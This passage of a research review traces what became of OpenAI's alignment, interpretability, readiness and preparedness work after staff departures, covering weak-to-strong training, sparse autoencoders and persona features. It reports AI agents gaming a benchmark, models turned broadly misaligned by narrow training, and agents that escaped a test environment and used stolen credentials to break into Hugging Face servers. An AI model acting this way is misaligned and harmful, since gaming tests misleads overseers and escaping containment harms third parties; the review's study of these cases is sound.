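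The agents also cheated. On maths problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but they let the agents submit unlimited predictions to the scoring system, so a method could score well partly because it suited those particular test questions.

Tests on other data are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths problems and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still twice the best human result. The second method recovered 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse.

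The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 in the original test. The researchers may therefore never have tested the 0.97 method at that scale.

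A second Anthropic study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents try to correct ten known faults in other models, such as deception and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users or agree with them). For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods did better than the researchers' and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had trained.

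Anthropic says this study builds on the weak-teacher experiment, and the paper cites OpenAI's 2023 announcement. The study brings the automated researcher closer but avoids the hardest part of the Superalignment problem. The researchers deliberately chose faults that public benchmarks can measure, whereas Superalignment dealt with behaviour that people can't reliably judge.

### Academic research

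Academics quickly took up weak-to-strong training, and some studied why it succeeds or fails. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. This fits the success of OpenAI's confidence method, which encourages the student to disagree with its teacher. The paper also traces the main limits to the teacher's quality and the training objective, and concludes that too much training makes the student copy the teacher's errors, as Burns and colleagues had seen.

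*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) combines weak-to-strong training with AI-assisted criticism. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the criticism helps improve the strong model. The idea is that a weak supervisor may be able to spot a flaw in an answer even if it cannot solve the problem or judge the whole answer. In tests of reasoning and alignment, the strong model kept improving over successive rounds of training.

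This research was still active in July 2026, when *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* appeared. Its bibliography includes studies that extend the same project by using groups of weak teachers, teaching reasoning through weak supervision, or applying the method to people's preferences.

Academics usually have much less computing power than OpenAI and can't use its private data on what ChatGPT users prefer, the data on which the original method did worst. Anthropic has comparable resources, but its one trial on a commercial model didn't produce a clear improvement either.

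### Sutskever's company

In June 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), whose only goal is to build safe superintelligence. It published no research in its first two years, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. The updates on SSI's website (2025) were about funding and leadership changes. In one, Sutskever wrote, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

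SSI has more money than most safety researchers. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion and employed more than 50 people, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). One of its investors expected a first model within days. The rumours were mainly about a model that keeps learning while people use it, which is a different problem from supervising a model smarter than its users.

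SSI has never published research, so its current lack of papers can't be compared with a normal rate of publication. It may be doing a great deal of research on supervision or none at all.

### OpenAI after the closure

Some of the work probably continued at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they were allowed to work on similar projects. Work on AI-assisted criticism is especially likely to have continued, because a model that finds mistakes in code also improves a coding product.

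Publications are an imperfect guide to how much of the team's research continued. Papers come out some time after the work is done, so OpenAI papers from 2024 would be weak evidence that anyone had taken over the old team's research. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, OpenAI's published work would understate what its researchers were doing.

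OpenAI's emphasis changed. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. OpenAI has since reorganised its safety teams several times.

Testing current models doesn't replace the Superalignment team's research, because a tester has to recognise a bad result, and the team was studying what to do when people no longer can. The same difficulty affects a newer proposal from OpenAI's leaders. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each increase. To apply such a rule, somebody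 would have to judge whether the safeguards work on a system smarter than the people checking it.

The problem is still unsolved. Paul Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board. Speaking for himself in a November 2026 conversation with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said that no single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will work out the solution, which is close to what the Superalignment team planned in 2023.

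| Line of work | Situation after May 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Leike and Kirchner study it at Anthropic; academics use public models | Moved outside; moved with loss of access for OpenAI's private preference data; undetermined at OpenAI |
| AI-assisted criticism | Academics develop it; OpenAI has a commercial reason to continue | Moved outside; undetermined at OpenAI, but likely to have continued |
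| An automated alignment researcher | Anthropic has built agents that do some of this work | Moved outside; undetermined at OpenAI |
| Grants for outside research | OpenAI contributes to a larger fund led by the British government | Moved outside, partly with OpenAI's money |

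## Interpretability research at OpenAI after the 2024 departures

The Superalignment team, which OpenAI closed in May 2024, included a group working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. OpenAI was still publishing on the subject at the end of 2025, with some of the same authors. By then, some researchers in the field had lost confidence in its main tool, the sparse autoencoder.

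A language model contains many simple units called neurons. Every neuron produces a number, its activation, for each word the model reads. Developers design the procedure that sets up the neurons, but not what the neurons end up representing (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Interpretability researchers hope the activations will reveal things that a model's answers don't, such as an intention to deceive.

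### Automatic explanations of neurons

Researchers used to study neurons by hand. They collected the passages that activated a neuron most and looked for something the passages had in common, which would take far too long for a large model. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave this job to GPT-4. They had it explain the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* describes a method with three steps:

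1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation, such as "Canadian cities".
2. Using only this explanation, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation at each word of a passage.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations and scores the explanation. A score near 1 means that they rise and fall together.

Suppose the passage is "We flew from Toronto to Rome", and the neuron's activation is 9 at "Toronto" and 0 elsewhere. If GPT-4 predicts 10 at "Toronto" and 0 elsewhere, the explanation gets a high score. The score would be much lower if the neuron had also activated strongly at "Rome".

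The researchers ran the method on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said in its summary that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, though more capable models wrote explanations that scored higher. Many neurons may have no good short explanation, because they react to several unrelated things.

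A high score could also be misleading. Leo Gao, one of the paper's authors, found a neuron that reacted to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored well. If 20 of 100 uses of "stop" follow "don't" or "can't", this explanation is right about those 20 but wrong about the other 80. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's published explanations more strictly. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect the explanations implied.

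### How a sparse autoencoder works

If single neurons mix several concepts, a better unit of analysis might be a pattern of activity across many neurons, which researchers call a feature. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that learns a large set of features and represents the model's activity at each word with only a few of them.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the equations for the version OpenAI used. Let x be the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one word. The first part, the encoder, calculates how strongly each feature is present:

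z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

W_enc is a table of learned numbers with one row for each feature, and b_pre is a learned offset. The TopK rule keeps the k largest results and sets all the others to zero. The second part, the decoder, then tries to rebuild the original activity from the features that are left:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Training adjusts both tables and the offset to reduce the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones.

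For example, let x be (2, 4), the offset zero and k equal to 1. The autoencoder encodes and decodes with the same three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder gives the first feature a strength of 2, the second 4, and the third 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.4. TopK keeps only the third. The decoder multiplies that feature's direction by 4.4 to get (2.64, 3.52). The reconstruction error is 0.64² + 0.48² = 0.64. Keeping only the second feature would have given (0, 4), with an error of 4.

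Earlier autoencoders used a penalty instead of the TopK rule to keep the number of active features low. They added λ times the sum of the feature strengths to the error, which also weakens the features that should be active. If the right strength is 5 and λ is 1, training minimises (5 − z)² + z, so the learned strength z is 4.5. TopK avoids this bias, but it makes the autoencoder use exactly k features for every word, however simple or complicated the text.

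Large autoencoders also waste many of their features. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not been active for 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features died during training. Only 12 million of the 34 million features in an autoencoder from Anthropic were alive. To reduce the number of dead features, OpenAI's researchers set the encoder to mirror the decoder at the start of training, and trained the dead features to reconstruct what the active ones had missed. Only 7% of the features in their largest autoencoder were dead.

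### The June 2024 paper

That autoencoder had 16 million features, and the researchers trained it on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens. One feature was active in phrases about people or things being flawed. Reconstruction error fell predictably as the autoencoders grew, but larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

To measure how much the 16 million features missed, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the reconstruction with setting the layer's activity to zero. Zeroing the layer damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

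OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that many features were still hard to interpret and that the company had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right. Fully mapping a leading model might require billions or trillions of features. The autoencoder examined only one point in GPT-4, so it couldn't show how the model computed a feature or used it later.

The paper appeared on 6 June 2024 with nine authors. Willison (2024) noted in *6th June 2024* that two of them, Sutskever and Leike, had already left OpenAI. A third, Jeff Wu, had left by late August. In the acknowledgments, the authors thank a colleague, David Farhi, for supporting the project after Sutskever and Leike left. So somebody at OpenAI wanted the paper finished, but it came out too soon after the closure to show that the research continued.

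Outsiders could only partly build on the research. OpenAI released the code and a set of autoencoders for GPT-2. For GPT-4, it released a website where people can browse the features but can't run the autoencoder on new text.

### Persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2025) is much better evidence, because it studies a problem that other researchers had described only that year and so can't have been left over from the Superalignment team. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. After OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, they asked it for quick ways to make money, and it suggested robbing a bank.

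They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find what training on bad advice had changed inside GPT-4o. They ran the same 44 prompts before and after the training and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then tested each one by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity. In the example above, adding twice the third feature to (2, 4) would give (3.2, 5.6).

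Ten features had the strongest influence on misalignment. Adding the strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. In some cases the feature became more active before the usual tests detected any misalignment, so it might serve as an early warning. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples also made it behave normally again.

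The researchers used the same 44 prompts to choose the features and to test them, which may exaggerate the effects. But the features worked in several badly trained models, and outsiders have since found similar ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), bad training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in every model tested, and weakened features for refusal and empathy. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses autoencoder features to prevent emergent misalignment during training.

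OpenAI published two follow-ups in December 2025. One addressed a weakness of the June method, which is that the feature that changes most isn't necessarily the one that causes the bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimated each feature's contribution to a particular answer as

−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

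Here a is the model's activity, ā its average, d the feature's direction, and g the rate at which the model's error on that answer changes with a. The result is large when the feature is unusually active and makes the answer more likely. The researchers calculated it for good and bad answers to the same prompts, then looked for the features where the two results differed most. This method needs only one model, while the June method compared two.

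The researchers tested the method on one model with emergent misalignment and another that agreed with users when it shouldn't. The same feature, which they associated with provocative language, ranked first in both cases.

The other follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at features that bad advice had weakened. Strengthening one of these features brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models.

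In 2024 OpenAI said it hoped to use features to monitor and steer its models. These studies did so in experiments on GPT-4o, but they don't show that OpenAI uses the features to check the models it releases.

These studies also used the 2023 method for explaining neurons. Wang and colleagues used it to help interpret their features, replacing GPT-4 with o3, a newer OpenAI model. The December study of helpful features used GPT-5. The researchers used the method alongside others, including reading examples themselves. Better models had written better explanations in 2023, so o3 and GPT-5 may well have improved the results, but the researchers didn't repeat the original scoring of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

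### Sparse circuits

Gao, who led the 2024 autoencoder paper, also tried a different approach. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models to be easier to understand from the start. They forced most of the models' weights, which are the strengths of the connections between a model's parts, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 weights was nonzero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, a neuron in an ordinary model has thousands of connections, and the researchers aimed for a few dozen.

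The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without hurting its performance, and called what remained a circuit. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detected an opening mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a later component copied that information to the end of the text.

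The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. To tell whether one list was inside another, a model averaged a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute this signal and cause an error, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting an error in advance is a stricter test of an explanation than judging whether it sounds right.

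But sparse models take a lot of computing power to train and run for what they can do, and the researchers don't expect them to match leading models. In a November 2025 interview with MIT Technology Review, quoted by the blogger mishka-discord, Gao hoped for "a fully interpretable GPT-3" within a few years. GPT-3 dates from 2020. The researchers also had preliminary results from connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one. Each connection works as a sparse autoencoder, the older tool.

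OpenAI released the sparse models, and others have continued the work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested one of them and found that many of its remaining weights had an understandable function. For comparison, the paper also examined an ordinary model from the Pythia family, which the non-profit EleutherAI developed for this kind of research.

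### Who did the later work

| Date | Subject | Returning authors | New authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Automatic explanations | None | Bills, Cammarata, Gao, Goh, Leike, Mossing, Saunders, Sutskever, Tillman, Wu |
| June 2024 | Autoencoder for GPT-4 | Gao, Goh, Leike, Sutskever, Tillman, Wu | Dupré la Tour, Radford, Troll |
| June 2025 | Persona features | Dupré la Tour, Mossing | Chi, Heidecke, Makelov, Miserendino, Patwardhan, Wang, Watkins |
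| November 2025 | Sparse circuits | Gao, Mossing | Baker, Coxon, Govande, Rajaram |
| December 2025 | Causes of misaligned answers | Dupré la Tour, Mossing | None |
| December 2025 | Helpful-assistant features | Dupré la Tour | None |

Thirteen people wrote the 2023 and 2024 papers. Only three of them, Gao, Tom Dupré la Tour and Dan Mossing, appear on the later work, but every later item includes at least one of the three. Sutskever, Leike and Wu had left the company. The other seven may also have left, or moved to different subjects at OpenAI. Fourteen people wrote the two 2025 papers, and 11 of them were not on the earlier ones.

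The research therefore depended on a few people who stayed and on OpenAI's willingness to give them new colleagues. OpenAI had a team for this work again by December 2025, when Dupré la Tour and Mossing credited its "Interpretability team" with helping them. According to the MIT Technology Review article, Mossing was leading the company's work on the inner mechanisms of models.

OpenAI's interpretability research continued into 2025, though it could easily have seemed to be over before then. In December 2024, six months after the autoencoder paper, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) called OpenAI's interpretability team "departed but not forgotten" in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes. The next paper in the table came out six months later. The one-year gap between the 2024 and 2025 papers was no longer than the gap between the 2023 and 2024 papers, when the Superalignment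 team was still working.

The same caution applies to 2026. Neuronpedia's *CircuitGPT-Python* (2026) lists the sparse-circuits model as a February 2026 release, but the research behind it dates from November 2025. In late November 2026, neither of the two posts featured on the front page of OpenAI's alignment blog was about interpretability. But a front page is not a full record of a company's research, and the four papers in the table appeared at a rate of about three every two years, so a gap would have to last about two years to suggest that the work had stopped.

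Jacob Coxon, who apparently co-wrote the sparse-circuits paper, left OpenAI for Anthropic and then resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

### Doubts about autoencoders

Any slowdown at OpenAI could also reflect wider disappointment with autoencoders. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, optimism about interpretability had given way to confusion by 2024 and 2025. Methods that worked on simple models failed on real ones, and teams mapping the same model's features got different results.

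Barez and colleagues list several known faults of sparse autoencoders besides dead features. Some features duplicate others, some general features split into narrower ones, and features can change when researchers repeat the training from a different random starting point. The last fault is a particular problem for safety work. If one autoencoder finds a feature for deception and another, trained on the same model, doesn't, it is hard to know what the first one found. The sparse-circuits paper raises a related objection, that a circuit built from learned features may reflect the researchers' choice of method as well as what the model does.

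In May 2026, Anthropic introduced an alternative, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes a target model's activity in words, and another rebuilds the activity from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. This approach combines the two OpenAI methods by explaining activity in ordinary language, as GPT-4 did in 2023, and checking the explanation by reconstruction, as a sparse autoencoder does.

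*AI safety at the frontier*, a review of recent papers, describes a test in which AI agents had to find out why a model had developed a planted fault, without seeing its training data. Agents succeeded with a new method that explains a model's activity in text, but failed with sparse autoencoders. The new method's explanations often contain invented details, and explaining the activity at a single point takes hundreds of tokens.

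Researchers still use sparse autoencoders despite these doubts. Anthropic used their features to examine Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models at the time, according to the guide *White-Box Interpretability*. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included a new variant of them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released what was then the largest open set of interpretability tools, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The piece also quotes an Anthropic researcher who warned that checking models for misalignment is becoming so hard that it needs new techniques, such as those based on interpretability.

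At OpenAI, the doubts may explain why Gao turned to sparse models, since the paper on them criticises methods that depend on learned features. They can't explain a general retreat from autoencoders, because Dupré la Tour and Mossing were still using them a month after that paper appeared. The 2024 work on scaling up autoencoders did become less visible. OpenAI had suggested that they might have to grow to billions of features, but those in its later studies had about two million, an eighth as many as the one for GPT-4. Two million may have been enough to study misalignment, and OpenAI could have built larger autoencoders without publishing them.

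| Line of work | Situation after May 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic explanations | OpenAI uses the 2023 method as a tool, with newer models; Anthropic has developed a new method | Continued in house until at least December 2025; research on better methods also moved outside |
| Sparse autoencoders | OpenAI has used them to study misalignment; Anthropic and others also develop and use them | Continued in house until at least December 2025; also moved outside |
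| Much larger autoencoders for leading models | OpenAI's later published autoencoders were smaller | Undetermined |

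## OpenAI's AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams

OpenAI's interpretability researchers published papers, so outsiders can check whether their work continued. This is much harder to check for three other OpenAI teams, because AGI Readiness gave much of its advice in private, press accounts disagree about what Mission Alignment did, and OpenAI denies that it closed Preparedness.

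### Miles Brundage's departure

Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, which worked on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI (Fortune, 2024). He announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years, and the company dispersed his team.

In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage gave three reasons for leaving. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on every subject he considered important. He wanted to be less biased about the company, and to be seen as less biased. He had also done much of what he set out to do, because he had already told the executives and the board where OpenAI fell short.

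Brundage found it hard to say which reason mattered most. His complaint about publishing resembles those of Hanna at Google and Kokotajlo at OpenAI, but is milder. Brundage thought it reasonable for companies to restrict what their researchers publish, and he had helped write OpenAI's rules.

He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he still recommended working there to most people, so his departure is weak evidence that OpenAI had turned against the team's research.

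### Where the team's questions went

Brundage distinguished between OpenAI's readiness to manage increasingly powerful AI and the world's readiness to do so, including by regulating OpenAI. Work on the company's readiness was mainly advice to executives and the board, so it could have continued or stopped without any public evidence.

The team's economics sub-team, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The company spread the other members among several teams, and Brundage was arranging to transfer some projects, which he didn't name, to Mission Alignment. One member who left after the team closed told colleagues that there seemed to be nowhere at OpenAI to continue that kind of policy research.

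Some of the older work had already become routine at OpenAI. The teams Brundage had led started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. They also led the work on its first several system cards, the documents in which OpenAI reports a model's risks and test results. OpenAI still published system cards in 2026, including one for its image generator.

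The team had not finished its scale of "levels of AI", which it was developing because Brundage thought the term AGI wrongly suggested a single threshold rather than a gradual increase. He hoped to publish a paper on the scale with OpenAI. If such a paper appears, its author list should show whether anyone at the company continued the project after he left.

### Economic research at OpenAI

OpenAI published at least four pieces of economic research between April and October 2026. The first, *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs. It sorts them by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change.

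The study doesn't assume that a job will disappear because AI can do many of its tasks. Customers may prefer a person, an institution may need someone it can hold accountable, or lower prices may increase demand. For example, if AI halved the time an accountant needs for a tax return, and the lower price tripled the number of returns people pay for, accountants would have 50% more work.

OpenAI has continued this line of work in house. Its *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* applied the same method to the European Union in June. In September, its *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) looked at people who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation.

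However, some of the economists doubted they were free to publish unwelcome results. Tom Cunningham left after growing frustrated with limits on what the team could publish, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relays reporting by *Wired*. In a farewell message, he wrote that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member had left.

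Publication counts can't show whether OpenAI withheld any studies. OpenAI's website lists the reports from April, June and September under "Global Affairs", where it also posts its positions on subjects such as national security. This placement fits Cunningham's description, although OpenAI's labels have been unreliable before.

Outsiders can now do some checking themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) released data on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries, which researchers can compare with employment figures. For example, if people use ChatGPT heavily for a task, economists can see whether jobs that consist mostly of that task are becoming scarcer. But the data describe consumers' use of ChatGPT, and OpenAI decided what to include.

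### The older policy research

A study of OpenAI's language by Wilfley and colleagues offers some evidence about the company's earlier policy research. They searched OpenAI's web articles and 180 publications by its staff, some with outside co-authors. They found "ethics" or a related word in 31 of the publications (17%), compared with under 4% of the web articles. They examined 30 of the 31, leaving out one they couldn't reach through OpenAI's website.

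Most of the 30 barely discuss ethics, and 24 use the word three times or fewer. The three that use it most date from 2018 to 2020:

- *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), 12 times
- *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), 11 times
- *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), nine times

OpenAI wrote the first and third of these with outside researchers, as it did 13 of the 30 publications. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that such collaborations encourage authors to discuss ethics explicitly. The collaborations also made the research easier to continue elsewhere, because some authors already worked outside OpenAI.

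The study provides much less evidence about what happened to the work after October 2024. Its data end in July 2025, nine months after AGI Readiness closed and before the changes to the other two teams. It also doesn't match publications to teams. All 30 publications contain the word, so they can't show whether OpenAI wrote about ethics more or less often over time.

The word is also a poor guide to a publication's subject. The paper on weak-to-strong training by Burns and colleagues is among the 30 because it mentions a dataset called ETHICS. A paper on export controls for AI chips would be left out if it never used the word, although its subject is much closer to what Brundage's teams worked on.

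The count for "policy" is an even more misleading measure of OpenAI's policy research. The word appeared most often in 2017, 143 times in OpenAI's web articles, but it usually had its technical meaning, the rule by which a program chooses its actions. "Governance" has fewer meanings, and its use fell from 33 in 2023 to 18 in 2024 and five in the part of 2025 that the study covers. Because most of 2024 came before the closure, the decline had probably begun while the team still existed.

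### Brundage's institute for auditing AI companies

In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that wants outside experts to audit the leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) describes its aim as stopping companies from judging their own work. The institute had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder.

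In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines an audit as checking a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against standards. Auditors would need "deep, secure access to non-public information". AVERI plans to write detailed standards, build tools and run a few pilot audits, but doesn't intend to become a large auditing firm. It also proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed.

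One of AVERI's tools, BenchRisk, rates the quality of the benchmarks that developers use to test models. An auditor could apply it to a company's private tests and report whether they were sound without revealing their contents. This would help outsiders judge internal safety work, because they usually see the results but not how good the tests were.

The institute, AVERI, continues part of AGI Readiness's work on whether companies are prepared, but with much less access. At OpenAI, Brundage could advise the executives and the board directly. Five companies, including OpenAI, have offered AVERI free use of their models, but AVERI can't learn from using a model how its developer trained or tested it. However, the institute can examine the whole industry and publish without OpenAI's approval.

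When Brundage left, OpenAI offered him funding and early access to models without asking to review his publications, and he hadn't decided whether to accept. AVERI does not list OpenAI as a funder, and it gets no more than half its money from any one source.

Brundage points to an earlier paper in which he and others had proposed auditing, almost certainly *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Auditing is therefore one of the clearer cases of a policy question that a researcher took up at OpenAI and kept working on after leaving.

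| Line of work | Situation after October 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own readiness | Mission Alignment received some projects; AVERI works on outside audits | Undetermined at OpenAI; moved with loss of access |
| The world's readiness | Later OpenAI posts and teams had similar tasks; Brundage works on it too | Moved outside; undetermined at OpenAI |
| Economic effects | The chief economist's staff publish regularly | Continued in house, with complaints about limits on publishing |
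| System cards | OpenAI still published them in 2026 | Continued in house |
| "Levels of AI" | Brundage hoped to publish a paper with OpenAI | Undetermined |

### What Mission Alignment did

OpenAI's chief executive announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, a month before AGI Readiness closed, and it lasted about 16 months. Platformer reported that the team was meant to promote the company's mission, while OpenAI said it was meant to keep AI systems safe and aligned with human values. The name fits both descriptions because a company can also use talks and internal documents to "align" its staff with a mission.

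The team may have had a third role, reviewing new products before release. According to a Chinese business-news article, *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), Joshua Achiam lost the power to do this when he stopped leading the team and became chief futurist. *OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐, 2026) makes a similar claim about a lost veto and attributes it to unnamed analysts. Neither gives firm evidence that he ever had such a power. If he did, closing the team ended this review as well as moving seven people.

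It is doubtful that those seven people had a research agenda. Press accounts describe the team's purpose but no method, dataset or series of papers. The best evidence for an agenda is that Brundage transferred projects, but outsiders can't trace them without knowing the projects' names. 吕 reported that OpenAI said the members were still doing similar alignment work, which is equally hard to check.

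Achiam's next job, as chief futurist, is easier to connect to the older research because it dealt with something close to what Brundage had called the world's readiness. He was to study how AI would change society and help institutions prepare, according to 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026). Achiam described the role as new and experimental, and left it in July 2026 after less than six months.

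That same month OpenAI hired Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. Ball and Achiam had a short handover. Ball had been one of AVERI's advisers in January, so he already knew the case for outside audits. According to 徐, his team would study how to regulate AI that improves itself and how AGI would affect employment, but would also work on legislative proposals and lobbying.

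Responsibility for studying the world's readiness for AGI may therefore have passed through four teams or posts in less than two years. The evidence for this is mostly that the job descriptions are similar, and only the first transfer involved projects that anyone has mentioned publicly. If so, Achiam was responsible for the work for most of that time, long enough to finish a one-year study, so the reorganisations alone wouldn't explain a lack of published research. Combining research with lobbying could also bring back the problem Cunningham complained of.

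### What Preparedness measured

Preparedness evaluations measure what a model can do, including things it would normally refuse. A biological test might measure whether a model can help an untrained person solve laboratory problems in making a dangerous virus. In a cyber test, the model might try to break into a protected network, and in a test of self-improvement, it might attempt the work of an AI researcher. The results help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

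The tester has to make sure that a low score doesn't merely reflect refusals. A model that refuses 90 of 100 questions about viruses and answers the other ten correctly scores 10%, although it may be able to answer all 100. Company staff can test a version trained not to refuse. Outsiders who use the public version can't tell as easily whether a low score reflects inability or refusal.

### The July 2026 merger and the dispute over Preparedness

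In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily. His job had included the preparedness evaluations. Stan notes that OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in under two years.

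Such a merger can give safety staff earlier access to new models. But it also makes one executive responsible both for making models more capable and for the staff whose findings might delay those models. A separate safety chief could at least take a disagreement to the chief executive.

Other senior staff left at about the same time, including the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who left after less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. An Axios source called the wider executive departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Even if that is right, the departures left few senior people who could describe the earlier safety teams' work.

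The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had closed Preparedness, which the company denied on 18 August. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts. Both sides agree that the work continues, split by subject, but they disagree about whether the people doing it are still a team. OpenAI says their leaders all report to Jain.

Constantin's article, which relied on the *Financial Times*, first appeared without a comment from OpenAI. The company's later reply only partly answers the objection that no single team now assesses all the risks together, because a manager who receives three reports may still lack staff who study how the risks combine.

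In an incident that became public that July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. Specialists in cyber risk might concentrate on the break-in, and specialists in self-improvement on how far the agents could act without people, so somebody also has to consider what those abilities make possible together.

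A list of the team's current members, or evidence that they still plan and report their evaluations jointly, would settle most of the dispute. OpenAI's statement identifies who manages the subject leaders but doesn't show that they work as a unit. The evaluations are best classed as "continued in house", since both sides say that the work goes on. It is unclear whether the work is as thorough as before.

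### Risk evaluations since July 2026

OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. The report is a valuable outside check, but investigating one incident can't replace testing what each new model could do.
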